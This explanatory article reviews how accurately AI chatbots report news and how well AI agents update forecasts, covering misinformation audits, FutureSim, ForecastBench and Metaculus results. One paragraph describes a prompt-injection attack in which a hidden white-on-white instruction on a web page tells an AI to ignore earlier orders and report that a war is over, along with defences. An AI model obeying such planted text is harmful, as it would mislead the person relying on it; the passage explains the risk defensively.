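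Chatbots differed widely in how often they repeated false claims. The Decoder lists rates of 10% for Claude, about 17% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 47% for Perplexity in August 2025. Each rate is based on only 30 responses. Claude repeated false claims in three and Gemini in five, so another set of ten claims could easily have reversed their order. By January 2026 the average for eleven chatbots was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same eleven again in May, but its public summary gives no rate. The January and May audits both used ChatGPT-5.2, which is now well behind OpenAI's newest model.

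Accuracy also depends on the language. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a NewsGuard audit in seven languages, in which the failure rate exceeded 50% in Russian and Chinese. That rate counts refusals as failures, so it isn't directly comparable with the 35%. An editor might want an AI to follow a foreign war because she can't read the local press, but she would then be relying on it most in the languages it handles worst.

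The Decoder reports that Russian propaganda networks systematically target AI models. In the newest test of state propaganda, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published in August, put 30 questions to popular chatbots and search engines. NPR and NewsGuard researchers based the questions on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had begun pushing between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some of the AI summaries above search results called for more caution. Some of the narratives were months old by the time of the test, so fact-checkers had had time to answer them.

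Chatbots can keep giving misinformation after a correction is published. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after publishing its own fact checks, and several models gave misinformation both times. For a correction to help, it has to appear in the search results, and the model has to give it more weight than the pages it contradicts.

Yle's journalists complained that assistants presented social media posts, think tanks and established newspapers as equally reliable. Czech Radio found that ChatGPT and Copilot cited a site that Czech army intelligence had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. In a 2026 test, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked chatbots, in French, for news from Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Playtech's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată* reports that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude supplied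 summaries and links, while Meta AI consistently refused. Some systems kept searching after reading pages that mentioned the sanctions, and didn't always warn the user. Because RSF asked for these outlets by name, the test can't measure how often they appear in ordinary answers.

OpenAI told RSF that it took the findings seriously and was examining them. Anthropic said it was evaluating its web search to find and correct cases where users see less credible or less relevant sources.

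Restricting the sources is a simpler defence. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a curated database of evidence as the most promising current approach to automated fact-checking. The public chatbot on ChatEurope (2026), a news site run by European media partners, similarly answers only from the partners' articles. It received almost 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. The team found it hard to make the model rely on the articles instead of its general knowledge, and found that vague questions were more likely to bring up articles from the wrong period. A closed collection excludes planted stories, but it also lacks news that none of the partners has covered yet, such as a ceasefire announcement.

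A web page can also contain instructions for the AI that reads it. For example, it might include a command to ignore earlier orders and report that the war is over, written in white on a white background so that human visitors don't see it. This can work because a language model receives the editor's request and the retrieved page as one stream of text, and has only its training and the labels added by the surrounding software to distinguish which part to obey. Developers train models to disregard commands in retrieved pages and use separate filters to catch suspicious ones. These defences stop many attempts, but they aren't guaranteed to stop every one. Limiting what the agent can do is more dependable. An agent that can only read pages and message one editor can't send her files to a stranger, though it can still mislead her.

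### Were the audits fair?

The EBU and BBC study used common search questions on which most of the broadcasters had published something. The questions were chosen without regard to difficulty and weren't meant to trick the chatbots. NewsGuard's audits are deliberately adversarial, since two of its three prompts push the chatbot towards a falsehood. An editor who asks neutral questions about a ceasefire should therefore expect fewer errors than NewsGuard's average, except when a rumour is just starting to spread.

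The EBU and BBC study may have been unfair to Gemini. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and the study suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. Graders noted incorrect or unverifiable source claims in 54% of Gemini's answers, compared with no more than 4% for any other assistant. Without that opening request, Gemini might have made far fewer such claims, though the 42% of its answers with no direct link would still have been hard to check.

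The graders also had a stake in the results. They worked for broadcasters that compete with AI companies for readers, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright. The study reduced the risk of bias by hiding the assistants' names and having a project team check the evidence for every significant issue. Graders had little room for bias when checking the Pope's name or the wording of a quote, but more when judging context.

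Testing free versions was reasonable for a study of what the public sees, but an editor could pay for something better. ChatGPT's free version was using GPT-4o at the time, which is now several generations old. Stronger models do seem to help. ChatEurope began with the fastest model available, but its answers left out details from the articles. They clearly improved when the team switched to a slower, more capable model. Search also helps. On a Google benchmark of factual accuracy, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2% on those where it could search, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. These were separate parts of the benchmark, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the effect of search.

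It would also help to know how people score on the same grading. Journalists make mistakes too, and the assistants' 81% would be less alarming if, say, 60% of hurried reporters' answers had at least a minor issue. The comparison would depend heavily on the question. Graders found significant issues, other than with sources, in 40% of the answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and they would probably have objected to a short answer from a journalist as well. But hardly any journalist would have named a dead pope as the current one. The organisers could measure the difference by asking reporters to answer the same 30 questions under a time limit and mixing their answers in with the assistants' before grading.

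## Can an AI agent revise its judgements as news arrives?

To give the editor a good estimate of whether the ceasefire will last, an agent must notice which articles bear on the estimate, decide how far they should change it, and remember the reasons for the previous one. An agent that reports each day's news correctly can still do this badly. Most forecasting tests don't measure this ability, because they collect only one forecast per question. FutureSim, the news replay that Goel and colleagues published in May 2026, tests monitoring and judgement together by having an agent maintain hundreds of forecasts for three months.

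### How FutureSim works

Goel and colleagues used a language model to turn more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles from early 2026 into short-answer questions, such as who would be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. The questions were worded as if the outcome were still unknown. The researchers removed questions that models could answer confidently from news up to June 2025. They also removed questions that models still got wrong in April 2026 with full web access, because the answers on record might be wrong. After several rounds of checks, 330 questions remained.

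Some questions did not require a real forecast. One asked which country a health agency would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles in April 2026. The researchers discarded it because, according to a model with web search, public reports had already pointed to Mexico in November 2025. About half of the questions they kept concern war or international politics, and almost a quarter concern sport.

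The replay begins on 24 December 2025, and the questions resolve between 1 January and 28 March 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models tested. The archive holds 7.36 million articles, of which 244,000 arrive during the run. The agent can search everything in the archive published up to the simulated date, but not the live web.

The agent has only two built-in commands, one to submit or revise a forecast and one to move the simulation to the next day. It decides what to search for, which of the 330 forecasts to revise, and when to stop for the day. The researchers choose the subjects, but the agent has to find the relevant events without being told which of the day's articles matter. When a question resolves, the agent sees the answer and its own score, and can draw lessons for the questions still open.

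### Scoring an open answer

The agent may name up to five outcomes for each question and give each a probability. The probabilities can add up to less than 100%, which leaves room for outcomes it hasn't thought of. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors over the outcomes it named and the true one, where the target is 1 for the true outcome and 0 for the others. A higher score is better, unlike with the ordinary Brier score.

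Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance to the candidate who wins and 30% to one who loses. The errors are 0.4 and 0.3, so the score is 1 − 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.75. With the two probabilities swapped, the errors are 0.7 and 0.6, and the score is 1 − 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.15. An agent that makes no forecast has an error of 1 on the true outcome and scores 0, while an agent that is fully confident in a wrong answer scores −1.

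Goel and colleagues published one of GPT-5.5's forecasts on Nepal as a sample. It gave Balendra Shah a 34% chance of becoming prime minister, gave four other people between 5% and 18% each, and left the remaining 23% unassigned. Shah became prime minister, so the forecast would score about 0.51, which is respectable given that it put his chance below 50%.

An agent can easily score below zero. If it names a single outcome with probability p, and the real chance is c, its average score is 2pc − p². This is highest when p equals c and negative when p is more than twice c. An agent whose answers are right a quarter of the time would score 0.06 on average by stating 25%, 0 by stating 50%, and −0.19 by stating 75%.

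### The results

Goel and colleagues ran five models, each in a harness that suited it: GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, Qwen3.6 Plus in OpenCode, and Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The runs were long. GPT-5.5 took about 3,700 turns in a single run, and Codex had to condense the accumulated text several times to fit the model's limit.

GPT-5.5 scored highest by a wide margin. At the end of the replay, the answer it rated most probable was right on about 25% of the questions. DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, the three models whose developers publish their parameters, finished with negative scores, so they would have done better making no forecasts.

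Qwen made forecasts for only 36.7% of the questions and became more overconfident as the weeks passed. GLM was cautious but revised its forecasts less than any other model. DeepSeek revised almost all of its forecasts and improved a lot from a weak start, but it often gave probability to answers like "no new appointment" and lost points when somebody was appointed.

GPT-5.5 was overconfident too. Of its wrong final answers, it rated 27.4% as at least 50% likely to be right, and 9.1% as at least 75% likely. On 330 questions, that means roughly 68 wrong answers rated at 50% or higher. Even if it also rated all of its roughly 82 right answers that high, only about 55% of the answers in that group would be right. The true share is probably lower, because it must have rated some right answers below 50%, as it did with the forecast on Nepal.

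An accuracy of 25% on open questions isn't comparable to 25% on yes-or-no questions, where it would be terrible. In an election with five candidates, an agent that knows nothing about them will name the winner 20% of the time. If a tester instead asks "Will this candidate win?" about each of the five, the agent can answer no every time and be right 80% of the time. Real open questions are harder than picking from a list of candidates, because the agent has to come up with the possible answers itself.

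The researchers had also removed many easy questions. In a further test of the four best models, there were 229 questions out of 330 that none of them got right, and 33 that all four got right. The same agents would have scored much higher on an easier set of questions. The 25% is therefore mainly useful for comparing agents on these questions, and is a poor guide to how often an agent would be right about the editor's war.

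All five models are now old, and no published FutureSim results cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon. Newer models seem to make better single forecasts. On a benchmark of past questions run by the forecasting company FutureSearch, Claude Opus 5 had an error of 0.120 in the summer of 2026, against 0.132 for Opus 4.8. But that benchmark doesn't involve revising forecasts, so it can't show whether newer models have become better at it.

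### How much did the news help?

Goel and colleagues reran GPT-5.5 under different conditions to find out where its accuracy came from. In one run, they froze the news archive on the first day, so the agent could still search millions of older articles and revise its forecasts daily, but it received no new articles. Its final accuracy was 17.9%, compared with 24.8% in the normal replay. Only the supply of new articles differed, so the gap of about 7 percentage points, or 23 questions, estimates how much three months of news improved this agent's accuracy. With 330 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points from chance alone, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

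More worryingly, the agent in the frozen run kept revising its judgements, and these revisions mostly made it more confident in what it already believed, until its score fell below zero. A quiet day is a reason to raise the estimate that a ceasefire will hold only if the system would have received news of a collapse, and an agent reading a frozen archive wouldn't have. The editor's system could also become steadily more confident without new evidence if its news feed stopped without an error message.

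In another experiment, the researchers asked GPT-5.5 each question separately, one day before it resolved, without showing it any earlier forecast. Accuracy rose to 31.2%. The agent in the normal replay could have read the same articles by then, so it hadn't made full use of them.

The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from stubbornness, because the fresh agent had other advantages. Besides having no old forecast to revise, it had only one question to think about, and its forecast was never more than a day old. The agent in the replay had to divide its attention among hundreds of questions and may have last looked at some of them weeks earlier. Accuracy rose from 24.8% to 31.2%, but the fresh agent's score, which depends on its probabilities, was not significantly better. It picked the right answer more often but spread its probabilities poorly, so an editor who wants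 to know the chance that a ceasefire will last would benefit less than the rise in accuracy suggests.

How the agent searched mattered at least as much as how fresh the news was. When the researchers replaced its searches with a single query for the question's title, run one day before resolution, accuracy fell to about half of the 31.2%. This was no better than the agent with the frozen archive, which could search any number of times but only in old news.

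### Old forecasts and old notes

Agents that start from different forecasts are hard to compare, because a bad starting point leaves more room for improvement. Goel and colleagues therefore started every agent from the same weak forecasts, the first ones made by Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM improved less, and Qwen hardly improved at all. None of them had raised its score to zero by the end of the replay, even though each agent could see, as questions resolved, that its scores were negative. GPT-5.5 was capable of better forecasts, since it had scored above zero from the first day when it started from its own. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents stayed anchored to the poor forecasts they had inherited.

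The agents' instructions may explain part of this. The experiment used the researchers' own harness, whose standard prompt tells agents not to forecast a question from scratch unless they find specific new evidence, and to skip questions that have none. This sensibly stops an agent with good forecasts from changing them at random, but an agent that inherits bad forecasts and follows the advice will keep many of them. The advice would also prevent the editor's system from raising its estimate after sixty quiet days. Repeating the experiment with a prompt that invited agents to doubt the first forecasts would show how much of the anchoring comes from the models themselves.

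The agents improved very quickly on the 46 questions where they all revised their forecasts at least once. They probably all reacted because strong evidence arrived on those questions. Still, the result suggests that much of the problem was forecasts that the agents never revised.

Notes can cause a similar problem. An agent that works for months can't keep everything it has read in view, so it writes notes to consult later. Goel and colleagues saw agents treat the reasons and lessons in these notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. In the ceasefire job, an agent might write in week one that "the northern militia supports the deal" on the strength of one interview. By week six it can see the note but not the interview, so it has no reason to doubt the claim. The note would be safer if it included its source, its date and how sure the agent was.

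Still, all three models tested did worse when the researchers took away their ability to write and read notes. The notes stored lessons from resolved questions and evidence that would have taken many searches to find again. When a search turned up only weak or outdated articles, an agent with notes often kept a reasonable earlier estimate, while one without them reasoned afresh and moved too far towards a plausible but unsupported answer.

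The researchers' harness organised these notes by giving each question its own note of up to 1,000 characters and keeping general lessons separately. It required the agent to update its notes before moving to the next day, and showed it how much room was left in its context, the text that the model can read at once. All the models that had started with negative scores rose above zero in this harness. Even Opus 4.6 was better calibrated in it than in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Goel and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound because better tools and a larger archive would probably raise them further.

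More reasoning before each answer also improved GPT-5.5's forecasts, although the benefit levelled off at the second-highest of its five settings. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy fell much less than its score, which was deeply negative. The model could often still name a likely outcome, but it was very bad at estimating how likely that outcome was.

### Comparison with market prices

Some of the questions matched contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market, so Goel and colleagues could compare the agents' probabilities with prices on the same dates. GPT-5.5 was ahead of the market on a few questions, including the Portuguese presidential runoff and the winner of the Super Bowl, on which people had traded $700 million. It was much worse than the market on a Grammy award and on the British by-election in Gorton and Denton. On Nepal, it cited reasonable evidence and moved its probability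 in the same direction as the price, but somewhat later. The archive contained no social media posts, which probably explains some of the delay.

A handful of markets can't show that an agent forecasts better than the crowd. An overconfident forecaster gives high probabilities early, so it seems ahead of the market when it happens to be right and misses badly when it is wrong. GPT-5.5's mix of early successes and large misses is roughly what one would expect from such a forecaster.

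*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 Polymarket events from March to June 2026. The models forecast each event on the same series of dates, using only news published by each date. Unlike the agent in FutureSim, they could not choose when to revise, but the shared dates make their revisions easier to compare.

The models' forecasts got better as events unfolded. Their average Brier score improved from 0.670 on dates in the first third of an event to 0.606 on dates in the final third. (These scores are much higher than on yes-or-no questions because most of the events had several possible outcomes.) Without access to news, the scores stayed flat. The improvement was also concentrated on dates when the agents had found more new information, which is good evidence that the models were responding to the news. All 12 models still did worse than the market prices,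 which scored 0.498. The best model scored 0.546.

### Updating one report at a time

Expert human forecasters are accurate partly because they revise their forecasts often, according to research cited by Goel and colleagues. An agent can imitate this habit by writing down its current belief in a fixed format and rewriting it after each new piece of evidence. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested such an agent on yes-or-no questions. Its belief state consists of a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side, and a list of open questions. At each step, the model reads the question and its history, rewrites the belief state, and chooses the next search or web page. It must submit a forecast after at most ten steps.

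Murphy shows one run in which the agent forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The agent started at 50% and dropped to 5% after its first search, because attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after reading that Donald Trump had signed an executive order and that Google Maps had changed its label. The next seven steps didn't change its estimate. In its final reasoning, the agent noted that WorldAtlas used static images, which somebody would have to redraw by hand, and it submitted 28%. The site didn't make the change in time.

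The agent's final estimate was good, but its earlier estimates changed erratically. Going from 5% to 65% multiplies the odds by 35, which would be reasonable only if the evidence were 35 times as likely to appear when the site was going to change its map as when it wasn't. The last drop also came from rethinking old evidence, not from a new report. Four other runs on the same question missed the point about static images, and all five runs averaged 57%.

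The model in this agent writes a new probability without using a formula. Murphy also tested a stricter version based on Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old odds by a likelihood ratio to get the new odds. The ratio measures how much more expected the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. To estimate it, a language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the evidence would be in each case. Software added 0.5 to both ratings, to avoid dividing by zero, and divided the first by the second.

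Suppose the editor's system gives the ceasefire a 40% chance of lasting, and a report of shelling arrives. The model rates how typical such a report would be, giving it 3 if the ceasefire is going to last and 8 if it is going to collapse. With 0.5 added to each rating, the ratio is 3.5/8.5, or about 0.41. Multiplying this by the old odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, gives new odds of 0.27, a probability of about 22%.

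If five newspapers report the same shelling and the system treats each article as separate evidence, it multiplies the odds by 0.41 five times, and the estimate falls from 40% to below 1%. Murphy's formula reduces this problem by raising each ratio to a power below 1. At a power of 0.35, which worked best in several of his tests, one report lowers the estimate from 40% to 33%, and five lower it to 12%. That is still too low if there was only one incident. Grouping the articles by event before updating would keep the system from counting the same incident five times.

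The stricter method, which uses Bayes' rule, was less accurate than the model's own probabilities. Murphy compared the two on 80 questions, with the same evidence in the same order, using an index on which 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The model's own probabilities scored 70.4, the best version with Bayes' rule scored 65.7, and the starting estimates without any evidence scored 63.1. Bayes' rule is correct, so the errors probably come from the model's ratings. The model seems better at weighing a whole body of evidence than at rating how typical one search result is.

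Across 400 forecasts, the written belief state raised the index by 3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2 for Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with it. Murphy doesn't know why. Most of the gain came on questions taken from prediction markets, where the prompt included the market price. The Gemini models' forecasts also varied much less between runs when they kept a belief state. Perhaps the belief state mainly stopped them from moving away from a good starting estimate.

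Murphy averages several runs so that one unlucky search has less influence, which works best if the runs are independent. In a small FutureSim experiment, Goel and colleagues showed three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 the average of their forecasts. Their forecasts moved closer together, although the scoring rewarded the copies for differing from the crowd when they had information it lacked. An editor who runs several agents to get a second opinion should therefore not show them each other's estimates.

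### From one day to the next

Murphy's agent does all its updating in one session, using evidence that already exists. So does the agent in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, November 2026). When it finishes a line of research, it writes a belief state, and the harness then deletes the raw search results. Each new belief state replaces the old probabilities and plans but can only add to the list of evidence and sources, so a later revision can't drop evidence that contradicts it. On 126 Polymarket questions, this method improved the Brier score of a Qwen3.6 model without further training from 0.221 to 0.193.

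The results are less clear when an agent carries its beliefs across weeks. Ye and colleagues gave their 12 models a notebook that passed from one forecasting date to the next. The notebook cut the typical cost of research by 24%, but it improved the Brier score of only 6 of the 12. In FutureSim, by contrast, every model tested did worse without notes. This is probably because an agent in Forecast-Dojo works on one event at a time and can find the evidence again, while an agent in FutureSim has 330 open questions and can't repeat all that research every day. The FutureSim agent's notes also contain lessons from questions that have already resolved.

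Models can react too strongly to new information as well as too weakly. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes experiments in which models searched for good biochemical designs and received new data after each attempt. The experiments tested whether the direction of a model's next revision could be predicted from its current belief. It should not be predictable, because a forecaster who expects to be more confident tomorrow whatever happens should already be more confident today. The models failed this test because they gave the new data too much weight and largely overwrote their earlier beliefs.

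The same agent can both overreact and anchor, though the two seem like opposites. The models had the biochemical data directly in front of them, as Murphy's agent had the executive order when it jumped from 5% to 65%. In FutureSim, the agent had to decide to reopen a question before it could react to any news. An agent might therefore leave a forecast untouched for a month and then change it too much because of one article.

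A harness can guard against excessive jumps in an agent's estimate by requiring the agent to give reasons. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that must state its belief before it sees each search result, and then explain how the result changes that belief or why it changes nothing, for example because the article repeats a source it has already counted. The explanation may not give the real cause of the change, but an editor can at least see from the record which article moved the estimate.

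A scheduled check is more useful for forecasts that nobody has reopened. The editor's system could keep its running estimate and, once a week, have a second copy of the model estimate the same probability without seeing the old number or the notes. If the running estimate is 60% and the new one is 25%, either the notes contain something the second copy didn't find, or the first copy has failed to account for newer evidence. The system could then search for the facts on which the two disagree before it sends the editor a new number.

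## Do AI systems forecast events as well as the best humans?

Forecasting is the best-measured form of judgement about the news, because researchers ask about events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that this removes the risk that a model saw the answers during training, as it may have with an old exam. Grading is also easier than in the news audits, because forecasters fix the criteria in advance.

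Developers often test their systems on past questions instead, because they don't have to wait for the results. According to the Hindustan Times, forecasting startups give their AIs snapshots of old data and rerun them on the same questions to learn from their mistakes. Such tests can leak the answers, because a model's training data may include the outcome or a search may return a page edited after the event. A developer who tries a hundred versions on the same questions will also end up with one that suits those questions but may do worse on new ones. FutureSim's dated archive limits the leaks, but in general a claim of superhuman accuracy on past questions deserves less weight than a modest result on questions that were still unresolved when the AI answered.

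An AI's score on open questions means little without a human score for comparison. The usual standard is the superforecaster, someone whose record is among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

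### How a leading forecasting bot works

A forecasting bot is an AI system entered in a forecasting tournament, usually one or more language models in a harness. Cassi AI developed one of the most accurate bots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how it works.

The system first breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries. If the question is whether a ceasefire will last ninety days, the smaller questions might be who enforces the agreement and how earlier truces between the same governments ended. It then retrieves documents and filters out those that are old or irrelevant. Several models make forecasts from the remaining documents, and another language model analyses their reasoning and produces a single probability. Between January and July 2026, Cassi kept this design but improved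 how the system gathers and organises information.

When models disagree, averaging their forecasts gives a lower (better) Brier score than the models get on average. Suppose three models give the ceasefire a 20%, 40% and 60% chance of lasting. If it lasts, their Brier scores average 0.387, while their average forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If it collapses, their scores average 0.187, while the average forecast scores 0.16. The gain is about 0.027 in both cases because it always equals the variance of the forecasts. Models that agree gain nothing from averaging, which is a good reason to combine models from different companies. A model that is much better than the rest may still do better alone.

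Cassi's last step is more flexible than averaging the forecasts, because the final model can discount a forecast that depends on a misread article. However, it may also give too much weight to a forecast that is well written but wrong.

Other developers try to give their systems better information. Mantic, a British startup, supplies its AI with paywalled datasets, the Hindustan Times reports. Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their track records to decide which to include in its forecasts.

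### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which regularly puts new questions to AI systems and scores the forecasts as the outcomes become known. Software generates half of each round's 500 questions from data series, such as share prices or records of armed conflict, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute considers these market questions a better test of human-like skill, because they often concern one-off events. Dominus (2026) recomputed many of ForecastBench's results from the published data and code in *The Copier Line*.

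In July 2026, the institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked highest in this group, which also included entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

The announcement depends on p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two forecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually claim a difference only when the p-value is below 0.05. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would still appear about four times in ten, so it is little evidence that the superforecasters are better.

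It doesn't prove that they are equal, either. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time will still pass the usual test of fairness in about 87% of 20-toss experiments, because 20 tosses are too few to reliably reveal the bias. To show that two forecasters are about equal, researchers would have to decide how small a difference counts as negligible, then collect enough questions to rule out anything larger. The superforecasters' score on market questions comes from only 57 resolved questions. The institute says that its results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

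### The argument over the human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity claim. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares 2026 AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. Dominus confirms the date, reporting that 39 superforecasters answered the questions once, on 21 July 2024. Good Judgment adds that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. It cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

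The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, so the institute compares each with the market. For every market question, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster did better than the market. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.100, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.017. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.022 on later questions.

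This comparison is fair if the market was as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. If prices have become more accurate, perhaps because bots now trade in the market, Cassi's result is more impressive. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had happened to get a favourable mix of easy and hard questions, and correcting for the mix changed their score by only 0.0006.

In another respect, the baseline favours the humans, because their score comes from the median of many people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than any one person's forecast. A commenter on an earlier announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute called it unfair to compare a single model with a crowd. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

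Good Judgment also criticises ForecastBench's questions. It says a sports database can settle one of them, whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. But the database can do that only after the tournament, so a forecaster still has to judge both players and their teams beforehand. Good Judgment's stronger criticism is that its clients ask about things like emerging risks, where data are sparse and ForecastBench is less useful.

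Early results on ForecastBench can also reverse. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By April, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. The institute that runs ForecastBench thinks these early rankings are fairly stable, and it waits 50 days before adding an entry to the main leaderboard.

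A new round with superforecasters would answer the main objection. The institute promised one for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment thinks the results of another single round would also go out of date, and wants a continuing competition in which people and AI systems revise their forecasts in public.

### Do the systems just copy the market?

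ForecastBench's prompts for market questions include a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so an AI system could do quite well by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Dominus calculated how much the price raises models' scores on the institute's Brier Index, where 100 is perfect, as on Murphy's index. The institute runs a set of general models with and without the price in the prompt. Without it, they scored about 51.5, barely above the 50 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. With it, they scored 68.1. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so their own reasoning made the forecasts worse. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

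Among 527 entries with enough resolved questions, Dominus found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and, after correcting for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The correction is needed because a few of 527 entries would seem to beat the market by luck. Without it, Cassi's system and the superforecasters did significantly better than the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out earlier, so he didn't find them by searching through 527 results. This argument holds for the superforecasters. But the institute had singled out Cassi's system because it was already leading on much the same questions, so its p-value could also be due to luck.

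The comparison is also harsher than Dominus suggests. Dominus describes the 442 entries as doing worse than the price in their prompts, but the benchmark's formula uses the price on the day the forecasts were due. That price is ten days newer, and its Brier score is about 0.008 better. An entry could therefore have improved slightly on the price in its prompt and still be among the 442.

The humans could also see the market price, and some of them used it. One superforecaster wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the parity between Cassi's system and the superforecasters, but it makes that parity less impressive. About half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so anyone's judgement can make little difference on those questions.

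Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The AI matched the market but did not beat it, and its explanations referred to market trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but a 92% forecast has a Brier score of only 0.006 when the event happens, compared with 0 for a 100% forecast, which scores the worst possible 1 when the event doesn't happen. The test also used past decisions, from November 2024 onwards, and the Federal Reserve makes only about eight a year.

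Whether a system needs a market price matters to the editor, because there may be no market on how long the ceasefire will last. The reference models' 51.5 is a reason for caution about general models that aren't given a price, although those models also couldn't search for news. Nobody has published the same comparison for Cassi's system, which does its own research.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

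The forecasting site Metaculus runs a public tournament, the Metaculus Cup, every season. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, describes it as a set of about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Participants earn the most points by being closest to the truth for the longest time, so they have to keep updating their forecasts.

AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Cup that ended on 5 September 2026, the Hindustan Times reports. People came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. No AI had won the Cup before. In the spring Cup, people came first and second and Preseen's system came third. In July, Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

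Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This makes it doubtful that the best systems owe their advantage to private data or elaborate methods.

Luck matters a lot in a tournament of fifty questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, only two of the people and two of the bots in spring's top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer Cup, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. Telling the Future compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Still, Liang's bot was also leading a separate competition for AI systems when it won, so its success probably wasn't all luck.

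The human competition was open to anyone, so the entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The scoring also rewards regular updating. A bot can recheck fifty questions every day for four months, while a person with a job may leave a forecast alone for weeks. The result therefore can't show whether bots or people judge better from the same evidence. But the ceasefire job also requires regular updating, so the editor has good reason to care about the Cup.

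Accuracy on questions that resolve within four months is weak evidence of accuracy on forecasts years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge on these longer-range forecasts, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus also runs FutureEval, which gives AI systems stronger human opponents and avoids the old baseline. Metaculus chooses ten professionals for their forecasting records on the site, and they forecast the same new questions as the bots. On 1 December 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the professionals had beaten the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question.

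The rules for the spring season were fairly careful, as Wilson explained in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). The professionals had three days for each of the 99 shared questions and could discuss them. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots, which had to answer in the last hour and a half. It chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

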